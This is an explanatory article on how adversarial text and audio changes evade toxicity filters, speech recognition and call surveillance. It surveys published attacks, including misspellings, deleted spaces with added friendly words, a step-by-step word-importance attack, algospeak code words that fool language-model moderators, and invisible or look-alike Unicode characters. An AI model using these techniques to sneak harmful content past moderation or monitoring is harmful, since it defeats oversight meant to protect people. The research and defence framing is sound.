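# Misleading text and voice signals: how adversarial changes evade content filters, speech recognition and automated surveillance

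## How machines monitor text and speech, and what it means to mislead them

Automated monitoring is the use of software to sort through text and speech in volumes too large for people to read or hear. Social networks use it to find abuse in posts, prison telephone companies use it on inmates' calls, and intelligence agencies use it on the messages and calls they intercept. The software turns each message or recording into a score or a transcript, which largely determines whether a person reviews the original.

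Most of this software uses machine learning, in which a program (the model) learns its behaviour from a large set of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how someone can alter a message or recording so that a person still understands it but the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation. A broader term, cyber-physical deception, covers misleading a machine through either digital data, such as text, or a physical signal, such as sound in a room.

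### From message to score

A content filter is software that scores or blocks text. The simplest filters use lists of forbidden words. More capable ones use a classifier, which assigns inputs to categories such as "threat" and "no threat", or a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) instructed to judge the message.

The software normalises text before evaluating it. It might convert capitals to lower case, collapse repeated spaces and map different computer codes for the same visible letter to one code. A tokeniser then splits the result into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, often tens of thousands of them. It usually keeps a common word whole, but it breaks words missing from the vocabulary, including most misspellings, into several fragments. Those fragments have no built-in connection with the word a reader sees.

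The classifier converts the tokens into a score, often between 0 and 1, and the filter compares the score with a threshold that the operator chose. In the simplest kind of classifier every token carries a weight, which the training examples fix. The classifier adds up the weights to get a total z and squeezes it into the right range with the formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a threatening message comes to z = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82, and the threshold is 0.8. The filter flags it. Now suppose a misspelling breaks up the one word that contributed 2.0 to the total, and the fragments contribute only 0.5. The total falls to 0, the score falls to 0.5 and the message goes through, though a reader would barely notice the difference. (Modern filters mostly use neural networks, where the effect of a token depends on its neighbours, so there is no single weight to knock out. The final comparison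 with a threshold is the same.)

The threshold matters more than it might seem because most messages are harmless. If a filter screened a million messages containing 100 real threats, caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, reviewers would get 90 threats mixed in with 9,999 false alarms. These figures are invented but plausible. An operator with a limited staff will want to raise the threshold, but the higher it is, the less someone has to alter a threatening message to get it past the filter.

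### From sound to searchable words

Speech needs an extra stage, automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded or live speech into text. A microphone or a telephone network captures the sound as a series of numbers, called samples, each giving the strength of the signal at one instant. A traditional phone line carries 8,000 samples a second and drops most of the sound above about 3,400 hertz, including some of the detail that separates an "s" from an "f".

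The recogniser cuts this stream into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. This gives about 100 frames for each second of speech, each containing 200 samples on a phone line. For every frame, the software computes features, usually the energy in each of several dozen frequency bands. The bands are narrower at low pitches because human hearing makes finer distinctions there. Some recent recognisers learn their own features from the raw samples.

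The model then searches for the word sequence W with the highest probability P(W | X), where X is the sequence of features. There are too many candidates to try them all, so its output may only approximate the best one. The probability depends on both how the frames sound and which words tend to follow one another, so context can help the model recognise a mumbled word. For the same reason, its mistakes are often plausible phrases instead of gibberish, and a reviewer who sees only the transcript may have no reason to suspect them.

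Once a call is transcribed, monitoring works much as it does for written messages. Software searches the transcript for listed words or passes it to a classifier, and flags some calls for a person to review. The reviewer may play the recording or only read the transcript. That choice matters to anyone trying to mislead the system, because a perturbation that ruins the transcript leaves the recording intelligible to a listener.

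The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). It is the number of words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), divided by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone speaks the ten words "please bring the blue bag to the station at noon" and the recogniser outputs "please bring the new bag to station at about noon". It replaced "blue" with "new", dropped the second "the" and added "about". Three errors over ten spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. If the two sentences can be aligned in more than one way, the WER by convention uses the alignment with the fewest errors. The WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but not as spoken words.

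A transcript with a high WER can still expose a speaker to keyword searches. A search of that transcript for "station" or "noon" would succeed despite its WER of 30%. If the recogniser's only error had been writing "moon" in place of "noon", the WER would have been only 10%, but the search for "noon" would have failed. Repeating a word also makes it more likely to be detected. If each word has a 30% chance of being transcribed wrongly, independently of the others, someone who says a listed word three times in a call has only a 2.7% chance (0.3 cubed) that all three are missed. At a 70% error rate, the chance is still only about 34%. Real errors are not independent, because a recogniser that gets a name or slang term wrong once will often get it wrong again, so the speaker's true chance of avoiding detection is probably somewhat higher.

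### What counts as a successful attack

Here f is the model, x the original input, y the correct output and δ the perturbation. An untargeted attack, or evasion, succeeds if f(x + δ) is anything other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) equals a particular output t that the attacker chose. For a filter with only two labels, "block" and "allow", the two are the same, because there is only one wrong output. The distinction matters much more for speech. Almost any garbling of the ten-word sentence above would count as evasion, whereas a targeted attack has to make the recogniser output one specific other sentence, word for word. Evading a speech recogniser is also a matter of degree, since a transcript can have one wrong word or many, so researchers tend to report it as a rise in WER.

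Both definitions also require that a person still understand x + δ, which the formula leaves out. With sound, the attacker literally adds small numbers to the audio samples and can limit their size. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A text perturbation is a list of edits, such as a swapped character or an extra word, and a single edit can change the meaning completely, so the only reliable way to check whether people still understand the text is to ask readers.

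How an attacker finds δ depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, so they can calculate how a tiny change to any part of the input would shift the output, and repeatedly adjust the input in the useful direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the internals, but may be able to submit inputs and see the resulting scores, or find out whether a post stayed up. An attacker who gets no feedback must rely on transfer, which means building the perturbation on a different model that they control and hoping it also works on the real one. A universal perturbation is computed in advance and works on many different inputs.

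Altered sound can reach a recogniser over the line, as a digital file or stream, or over the air, where a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone picks it up along with the room's echoes and background noise. Playback and recording can easily ruin a perturbation made of small, exact numerical changes, so a result from one setting is weak evidence about the other. Results against a fixed model are similarly weak evidence about an adaptive defender, who knows the method and changes the system to counter it.

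### Prison calls in the United States

Securus Technologies, which carries calls for American prisons and jails, has built models on years of inmates' phone calls, video calls and text messages. Its president, Kevin Elder, described the work to MIT Technology Review, and Scripps News repeated the main claims: the tool can monitor communications in real time, it can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated", and it had been in early use for about a year. The company also says it can build models for particular states or counties, and it trained one on seven years of calls from Texas prisons.

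All of this comes from the company that sells the tool, and it describes what the tool is meant to do, not how often it is right. Independent sources mainly discuss consent. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI model from Securus aims to expand phone call monitoring*, from a prisoners' rights publisher, notes that prisons tell inmates their calls are recorded, but that inmates probably do not know the recordings may train a model. Bianca Tylek, who runs the campaign group Worth Rises, objects that Securus charges prisoners for the calls while it collects the data. According to the same publisher, people review what the model flags.

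Securus very likely uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the calls first, but this is an inference. Elder spoke of pointing a "large language model" at the company's store of data, and such models usually take text. Some recent models accept audio directly, though, and his quoted remarks do not specify which kind Securus uses.

ABA Journal's *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls*, which relays reporting by ABC News, describes systems that use speech recognition to build databases of searchable words. Their vendors alert law enforcement when suspicious language turns up. One vendor, LEO Technologies of Los Angeles, sends investigators to the prisons it serves to collect local phrases and slang for its database. Because people update the database by hand, a new code word might work for perhaps a few weeks or months before someone adds it.

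### Unit 8200 and the Microsoft cloud

The other deployed system is much larger, and its operator, Unit 8200, has confirmed almost nothing about it. Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's surveillance agency, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. Public knowledge of its monitoring of Palestinians comes from journalists, who relied on unnamed sources and leaked documents, and in part from Microsoft, its supplier.

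The key account of text monitoring is The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, published on 6 August 2025 as part of a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Intelligence sources told the reporters about a system called "noisy message", which scans all text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and rates each one's risk by whether it contains suspicious words. It can pick out messages about weapons or about wanting to die, and it was still in use at the time of the article. This is close to the simplest form of the text process described earlier. The sources gave no figures for its accuracy.

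Unit 8200 used to select its targets first and then record their calls. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of "suspects". From 2022 it used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. It typically keeps a call for about a month, or longer when it wants to, so an officer who becomes interested in someone today can play back what that person said weeks ago. The Guardian based this on eleven sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on a cache of internal Microsoft documents. The documents suggest that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, was stored in the Netherlands by July 2025, though some of it may belong to other units.

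"A million calls an hour" was the project's internal slogan, not a measured figure. If it were accurate, a month's archive would hold 720 million calls. At one minute each, playing them all once would take 12 million hours, the full working time of about 70,000 people for that month. Even a tenth of that volume would be far too much for people to listen to, so the calls that officers hear must be selected by some other means.

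Calls can be retrieved without speech recognition. The Guardian's sources describe retrieval by person and place. Officers planning a strike in a crowded area would examine the calls of people in the immediate vicinity, which requires only a phone number and a location. The evidence for transcription comes from other sources and varies in strength.

The most direct evidence is the testimony of an Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems, reported in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). The officer told the Associated Press that the military uses Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls and audio messages, which it transcribes and translates. He searches the resulting text for terms and patterns, for instance to find people giving each other directions. Company data that the reporters saw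 also shows heavy use of transcription and translation tools after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

+972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* lists a speech-to-text tool among the services that the Defense Ministry bought. The ministry also bought translation tools, which made up about half of its average monthly use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the war. The documents do not show how individual units used any of these services. Unit 8200 has also trained its own language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The Guardian's version of that story, which the Irish Examiner carried, adds that the model was meant to understand spoken Arabic and that the training material included large volumes of telephone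 conversations. The unit is unlikely to have prepared all of that material by hand.

One direct witness and a good deal of circumstantial evidence support the claim that Israeli intelligence transcribes intercepted calls by machine. The stronger claim, that a speech recogniser runs over the whole archive of stored calls, is an inference that Microsoft's own account neither confirms nor rules out.

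Microsoft at first said that it knew nothing of civilian calls in its cloud. On 15 August it opened a formal review with the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibit storing call recordings obtained through mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, namely the Israeli Defense Ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had therefore decided to "cease and disable" specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. After the August article appeared, the Israeli military had told The Guardian that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had, which is difficult to reconcile with Microsoft's later findings.

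Microsoft's confirmation rests on the company's own business records, because its investigators did not open the customer's files, citing customer privacy. The inquiry ended on 4 June 2026, the announcement date given by Davies and Abraham (2026) in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use*. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the factual findings unchanged and announced five follow-up steps, including stricter checks before the company signs national security contracts. It lists language translation among the AI services Microsoft provides to the ministry but does not mention transcription. A few weeks earlier, a group of civil society organisations had complained in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure* that the company still had not disclosed which services it had cut off and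 which remained active.

The cut-off does not seem to have ended the surveillance either. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, report that the unit moved the data out within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites the Israeli newspaper Globes as reporting that the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026 and that military computing units have shifted much of their work to Amazon and Google. Someone in Ramallah who wanted to defeat the recogniser would not know which one was in use, and it may not be the one used in 2025.

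### Privacy from surveillance, escape from moderation

Some people, including dissidents and others who don't want a security agency keeping transcripts of their private calls, want such software to fail so that they can avoid surveillance. Others want to get threats or slurs past a platform's moderation. The same techniques serve both groups because the mathematics doesn't depend on who is speaking or why. The attacker looks for a δ that takes a score below a threshold or a transcript away from the words spoken, and the search is the same whether the score measures harassment or disloyalty. The targets also overlap, since "Noisy message" rates texts for talk of weapons and death, and a social network's filter for violent threats checks for much the same vocabulary.

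The systems themselves are also hard to classify as good or bad. Prisons monitor calls partly to detect potential suicides, according to ABA Journal. Several of the Israeli sources insisted that the call archive had prevented deadly attacks, while others in the same investigation said officers used it to blackmail people or to find an excuse for an arrest. A perturbation that defeated either system would defeat it for all of its purposes.

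People evading moderation have an advantage over people evading surveillance, however, because they get feedback. A post stays up or disappears, and its author can try again under a new account within minutes, which makes him a black-box attacker with plenty of queries. Someone on an intercepted phone call never finds out what the transcript said, so she has to rely on transfer from other models, and she gets one attempt per conversation. In this respect the technique favours the abuser over the dissident, which weakens the case for defending it mainly as a privacy tool.

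Failure is also more dangerous for her. Evasion only requires that the output be wrong, and a wrong transcript can be more dangerous than an accurate one. Mednick and colleagues quote an intelligence officer who had seen targeting mistakes that relied on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. They also note that OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech recognition and translation model, can make up text, including violent rhetoric. Those errors happened with no adversary involved. A speaker who deliberately causes more errors can't control what the incorrect output says. The Israeli military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but an analyst may skip the extra step of listening to the original audio.

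Perturbations cannot hide everything that surveillance collects. The record of an intercepted call includes the time and the names and numbers of the people on it, even if the recogniser gets the words wrong. A threatening post that gets past a filter has done most of its harm by the time a moderator deletes it, but an agency can keep the recording of an intercepted call for a month or more and run it through a better recogniser later.

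## English-language toxicity filters: misspellings, added words and coded speech

In early 2017 Google and Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, opened a public demonstration of a filter called Perspective. Anyone could type in a comment and see the model's toxicity score. The developers trained the model on millions of comments from publishers, which panels of ten people had rated on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". They defined a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave the discussion. The New York Times planned to run all its reader comments through Perspective and send the flagged ones to its moderators.

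In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) attacked Perspective's demonstration website on 24 February 2017. They took nine insulting comments from the website's examples and altered only the insulting words, by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, inserting a dot or spacing out the letters. The original comments had scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity, and the altered versions scored between 2% and 20%, about the same as harmless comments.

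The team tested only nine hand-picked sentences and didn't check whether readers still understood the altered versions, though people are unlikely to misread "idiot" with an extra "i". Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings, so an attacker had to try several and watch the score. But a misspelling that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them and search only once per word.

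The model also rated inoffensive comments as toxic. When the researchers negated the same nine comments, so that one said Trump voters were *not* morons, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Both failures suggest that the score depended heavily on whether the model recognised particular words, and much less on what the sentence meant.

### Six simple attacks on seven classifiers

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran a much larger test. They rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers, most of them trained on Twitter posts and two on Wikipedia comments. Five took whole words as input, and two took runs of one to five characters. They then wrote software to alter the hateful messages in each test set in six ways: swapping two letters inside a word, replacing letters with digits, splitting words with a space, deleting all the spaces, adding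 10 to 50 common English words at the end, and adding words typical of harmless posts. None of these changes required access to the model, although the last assumes that the attacker can guess something about the training data.

They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of flagged messages that really are hateful, recall R is the share of hateful messages that the filter flags, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A perfect filter gets 1 and a filter that catches nothing gets 0. The table gives the results for one classifier of each kind. (They learned from different data, so the rows matter more than small differences between the two.)

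| Change to the hateful messages | Character-based, attacked | Same, after adversarial training | Word-based, attacked | Same, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | | 0.76 | |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Words split by a space | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| All spaces deleted | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
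| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Words from harmless posts added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Unlike most current systems, which break an unfamiliar word into fragments, these word-based classifiers replaced every unfamiliar word with the same "unknown" token. A misspelt slur therefore looked the same as a misspelt "Wednesday". A character-based classifier loses less information. If someone doubles the "i" in "stupid", three of the word's four three-letter sequences remain.

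The extreme case is deleting all the spaces. A word-based classifier then receives the entire message as one unknown token, so it gives every such message the same label. That label could be "hateful", so the researchers also added the word "love" to push the classifier toward the non-hateful label. Together, the two changes reduced the F1 scores of all five word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less, while the two character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

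Whether removing spaces counts as a successful attack depends on the reader. Gröndahl and colleagues acknowledge that text without spaces is noticeably harder to read. They argue that a determined reader can still recover it, but they didn't test this with readers. A harasser who wants one victim to get the message may accept that difficulty, but a propagandist who wants thousands of people to read a post while scrolling probably won't.

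The columns for adversarial training show the results of the most common defence, in which the defender alters copies of the training messages as an attacker would, keeps the correct labels and trains the model on both versions. This restored most of the lost performance for most of the attacks. It worked best when digits replaced letters, because the software always made the same substitutions, so each word had only one altered form to learn. It did not help word-based classifiers against deleted spaces, because each training message became a single long "word" that would never occur again. With character-based classifiers, the operator can counter that attack by removing the spaces from all text, both in training and in use, which lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

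These results probably overstate how well adversarial training works. The same software produced the altered messages for both training and testing, so the defender had in effect seen the attack in advance. A six-letter word can be split in two in five ways, so a message of ten such words has nearly ten million versions (5 to the power of 10) if every word is split. The training data doesn't need to include them all, because the model can learn the fragments separately, which may be why its score recovered to 0.66. But the model would be much less prepared if an attacker switched to a kind of change missing from the training set.

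### Perspective's later versions and its closure

Gröndahl's team also resubmitted Hosseini's nine altered comments to Perspective. The scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, far above the originally reported figures, and the team concluded that Google had updated the model. But when the team used its own attack, removing the spaces and adding the friendly word, all nine comments scored between 0.15 and 0.37, below Perspective's upper limit of 0.40 for "unlikely to be considered toxic".

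Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, repeated some of the old attacks in 2022. Two of Hosseini's comments appear in all three papers:

| Altered comment | Original score, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Altered, 2018 | Altered, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate comment, "idiot" with a doubled letter | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Election comment, "moron" with a dot inside | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

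Google had fixed these particular weaknesses by 2022, one of them within about a year. But a developer would fix famous published examples first, so the table is weak evidence about misspellings that no paper had described.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February 2026 and is not offering direct help with moving to another system. Many academics used Perspective's scores to measure toxicity, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for such research. From January 2027, nobody outside the company will be able to check the results above against the model itself.

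### Finding the words that matter

Hosseini's team chose which words to alter by looking at them. Automated attacks make that choice by measurement. TextBugger, a well-known example, combines misspellings with the substitution of similar words. Attacks of this kind generally work in four steps:

1. Get the model's score s(x) for the original message x.
2. Delete each word in turn and score what remains. The importance of word i is the drop in the score, s(x) − s(x without word i).
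3. Starting with the most important word, try several replacements that a reader would still understand, and keep the one that lowers the score most.
4. Stop as soon as the score falls below the threshold and the label flips.

Stopping early keeps the number of changes small, which makes the message easier to read. Ranking the words in a 20-word message takes 21 queries, and each replacement takes a few more. A white-box attacker can skip most of these queries.

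Suppose a filter adds up word weights, as in the simple classifier described earlier, and flags anything that scores 0.5 or more. An insulting sentence has a total (called the logit) of 2.1, which gives a score of 0.89. One word has a weight of 2.0. Deleting it lowers the logit to 0.1 and the score to 0.52, so its importance, measured by the drop in score, is 0.37. Deleting a word with a weight of 0.3 would lower the score by only 0.03. The attacker therefore starts by misspelling the word weighted 2.0. The misspelling isn't in the filter's vocabulary, so it gets a weight of zero and the score is again 0.52, just enough to be flagged. The attacker then adds a friendly word with a weight of −0.8, which lowers the logit to −0.7 and the score to 0.33, and the sentence gets through.

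The attacker could also have kept the insult in its normal spelling and added three friendly words of −0.8 each, which would bring the logit from 2.1 to −0.3 and the score to 0.43. Gröndahl and colleagues see this as a flaw in treating hate-speech detection as classification at all. A classifier picks the class that the message as a whole resembles more, but a hateful message remains hateful however much harmless text someone adds to it.

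They suggest looking only for signs of hate, as an old-fashioned list of forbidden words does. In the example, this would mean banning negative weights. Adding friendly words would then have no effect, although the misspelling would still lower the score to 0.52. This approach would cause more false alarms, because friendly context is also how a filter recognises harmless swearing. Perspective was already bad at this in 2018, when adding a swear word to "You are great" raised the sentence's score from 0.03 to 0.82.

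These methods assume that the attacker can see the filter's scores. Someone who only sees whether a post stays up learns little from deleting single words, because most deletions don't change the decision. The usual solution is to rank the words by importance using a substitute model and rely on the ranking carrying over to the real filter. Ye and colleagues used a substitute this way to build their test set, training a language model called BERT on toxic comments to find the word that mattered most in each sentence.

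### What people actually write

Software-generated misspellings may not resemble the ones people use, so a filter hardened against the first kind could still miss the second. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) studied real posts on Facebook, where most of the team worked. They focused on engagement bait, posts that beg for likes and shares, which Facebook demotes. Engagement bait is a milder problem than abuse, but people who write it have the same reason to disguise certain words.

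The team drew up a list of ten types of perturbation from earlier research and from disguised public posts:

- Four type things between the letters: the same character after every letter, ordinary spaces after every letter, invisible spaces, or scattered punctuation.
- One scatters spaces at random, so that words break in odd places.
- Two replace letters with similar-looking symbols, or with pairs of symbols that together resemble a letter.
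- Three look like ordinary typing errors: neighbouring keys, swapped letters, and repeated or missing vowels.

(Invisible characters and look-alike letters are the subject of the next section.)

The researchers cite earlier evidence that training on disguised text alone doesn't protect a model, because there are too many possible disguises. They built a pipeline that repairs the text before classifying it. The first stage finds and removes a character repeated between letters. The second replaces look-alike symbols with ordinary letters, using a public list and 38 symbol combinations they added. Spelling errors are harder to fix with rules. English has 26 dictionary words that are one letter away from "like", including "bike", "lime" and "Mike", so a spell-checker has no obvious basis for changing "lime" to "like".

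The third stage therefore leaves the spelling as it is. A language classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and normally two words with similar spellings can have completely unrelated embeddings. The team's method first compares a word with a few hundred reference words. The similarity is the length of the shorter word divided by the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one into the other. For "stupd", this gives 5 against "stupid" (five letters, one edit) and 1.25 against "student" (five letters, four edits). A small neural network, trained on which words tend to appear near each other in Facebook posts, turns these similarities into an embedding. A misspelt word therefore gets an embedding close to the original's, even if nobody has listed that misspelling.

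Bhalerao's team measured the result by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bait post above a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 is guessing). Their pipeline scored 0.70 on normal text and 0.67 on disguised text, while a standard method based on runs of characters fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The pipeline was much steadier, but worse on normal text and only slightly better on disguised text. As a rough guide, averaging the two scores in proportion to how common disguised posts are puts the pipeline ahead only when more than two thirds of posts are disguised. An operator might do better by repairing only the posts that look tampered with.

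Ye and colleagues collected misspellings of offensive and political words that people had written on social media, and put them into real comments from news sites. They sorted the misspellings into five types: repeated letters, missing letters, symbols or digits in place of letters, random capitals, and capitals that spell out a second word, as in "democRATs". The last type is wordplay as well as disguise, and any filter that converts text to lower case will undo it.

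The team then paid five people to judge each altered sentence, a check that most attack papers leave out. Of the 2,120 sentences, the team dropped 413 after workers failed to identify the altered word. The workers accepted 1,339 of the remaining 1,707, or 78%, but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or substituted symbols. A test based only on the filter's score would have counted some of these rejected sentences as successful attacks.

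Four spelling correctors restored the original word between 58% and 76% of the time. The best corrector depended on how the word was disguised. Google's corrected 70% of repeated letters but only 32% of symbol substitutions, while a free program called pyspellchecker corrected 54% and 81%. A defender could run several correctors and compare their output, but each would also change some names and slang that needed no correction. Ye's team concluded that human-written perturbations still worked against BERT, a related model called RoBERTa, and Perspective.

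### Twitch's AutoMod

The studies so far mostly tested research models or a scoring service. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter in use on a large platform, the live-streaming site Twitch. Twitch's AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold back unwanted comments before they appear in a stream's chat, and each streamer can choose how strict it is. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four collections of hateful and harmless text to private channels and recorded which comments AutoMod stopped.

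At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught an average of 22% of the hateful comments. That average depends on the researchers' choice of collections, since AutoMod caught 41% in one but only 6% to 7% in two others, which consist of implicit hate, such as stereotypes and insinuations without slurs. To find out what triggered the filter, the researchers took 110 offensive comments it had missed and replaced each group's neutral name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then caught all 110.

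AutoMod did just as badly on harmless sentences. The team had a language model write sentences around 20 sensitive terms, for instance explaining a term or using it in an empowering way, which Twitch's rules allow. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of them at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a more lenient one. People who discuss the abuse they have received therefore also have a reason to misspell words on Twitch. A better spelling corrector would cause more of their messages to be blocked unless the filter also got better at telling harmless uses from abusive ones.

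Small changes to the text also got past AutoMod. Shukla's team tried six kinds of change on 50 offensive fragments, all of which AutoMod caught in their original form. With some of the changes, it caught only 4%. It still recognised a few very common slurs under nearly every disguise, perhaps because Twitch has seen so many people try to disguise them. Fifty fragments is a small sample, but the result fits the rest of the audit, which also suggests that AutoMod relies on recognising slurs.

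Twitch's larger problem is that most abusers don't need an adversarial example. Nearly four in five of the hateful comments got through undisguised, and about 90% of those contained no swear words. Disguise mainly helps people who insist on using a slur. AutoMod also assessed each message in isolation, and it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments after the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones.

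### Language models as moderators

Shukla's team gave Twitch's guidelines to several large language models, with no further training, and the models did better than AutoMod on the same kind of material. Language models are also trained on a great deal of misspelt text, so the tricks of 2017 may no longer work on them.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) provides the most direct test. Algospeak is wording that people use to hide their meaning from moderation software while keeping it clear to a general audience. The researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rank the six most revealing words in each. The earlier attacks had ranked words by deleting them. A researcher then disguised the words in order of importance, at five levels from about 10% to 50% of the sentence. The seven kinds of disguise included misspellings,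 phonetic spellings, abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases and code words. Seven language models then judged the resulting 700 sentences.

The oldest tricks, character swaps and phonetic spellings, mostly failed. At the heaviest level of disguise, six of the seven models would still have caught at least half of the statements with character swaps, such as "3" for "e", and five would have caught at least half of those with phonetic spellings. The researchers think this is because the substitutions follow well-known conventions that the models have also learned.

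Other disguises did work, and here the researchers' main idea comes in. The more heavily someone disguises a message, the less likely software is to detect it, but the fewer people understand it. They model the share of readers who understand a message at disguise level d as

U(d) = 1/(1 + e^(α(d − β)))

This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 1 and falls towards 0. β is the level at which half of the readers have lost the meaning, and α sets how steeply the curve drops there. The probability of detection, D(d), falls along a similar curve with its own midpoint and slope. To reach the most readers, a writer should choose the d that maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)), the share of readers reached by messages that get through.

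Code words that hide a statement from a filter can also make it impossible to understand. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, missed half of the statements once they contained about 2.7 code words. (An appendix table gives 3.7, but the lower figure fits better with the paper's statement that 80% escaped with four code words.) However, the same model decoded statements with a single code word only 40% of the time. The fitted curve implies that about 7% of such statements escape detection, and multiplying the two rates gives roughly 3% that both escape and are understood. With four code words, most statements escape, but the fitted curve implies that practically none can still be understood.

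That calculation treats GPT-4o-mini as the reader, which is the weakest part of the study. No people took part, and the researchers measured "understanding" by asking the models to reconstruct the disguised words. A model that has never seen a code word is a reasonable stand-in for a stranger, but a poor one for a member of the group that invented it. For that group, β is much higher and the code word barely reduces understanding.

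When misspellings turned important words into different real words, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each missed half of the statements after about three or four changes, yet they could still reconstruct the original words at every level tested. Fillies and colleagues suggest that the misspellings disrupt patterns the models rely on for detection but leave enough of the surface text to reconstruct the words. If so, moderators might do better by having the model first rewrite a message in plain English and then judge the rewritten version, though the study didn't test this.

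The test is also limited as evidence about toxicity filters because it covered only 20 English sentences and concerned false claims, not abuse. To spot a false claim, a model has to follow the whole sentence, whereas one recognisable insult may be enough to flag a comment as toxic, so the disguises could well be less effective against a toxicity filter. All seven models are also weaker than the best now available. A more specialised system may not help much with disguised text. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev, a purpose-built judge sold by TypeSafe AI, with five general language models on harmful requests disguised by translation or re-encoding, and found neither Jev nor the general models more robust overall. The paper lists only Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory as affiliations and includes no statement of funding or interests.

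If language models take over moderation, misspelling will probably lose most of its value, and people who want to evade the filter will have to rely on shared knowledge that the model lacks. This favours closed groups, such as activists or people trading abusive material, who can agree on a code in advance and then use it in public posts. A code works much less well for insulting a stranger or spreading a false claim to millions, because any explanation public enough to reach that audience will also reach the moderators.

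## Invisible characters and look-alike letters

Misspellings and code words change what a reader sees. An attacker can instead change the numbers a computer stores for a text while its appearance stays the same or almost the same. For example, the title of *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,000 invisible characters. The researchers tested this kind of change on eight language-processing systems and found a weakness in every one.

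Scammers had used such tricks for years. In July 2000 a fake PayPal site collected passwords at an address with a capital "I" in place of the final "l". *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) listed 24 invisible characters that an attacker could use against commercial language software. It also described a 2018 phishing campaign that used such characters to get malicious links past Microsoft's Office 365. *Bad Characters* covered four kinds of change and tested them on several tasks.

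### Same picture, different numbers

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software follows, gives every character a number called a code point. In 2021 it covered 143,859 characters, many of which look alike. The Latin letter "a" is number 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is number 1,072. A font turns the numbers into shapes, and many different sequences produce the same picture. If each letter of a ten-letter word has one look-alike, there are 1,024 ways (2 to the power of 10) to store that word.

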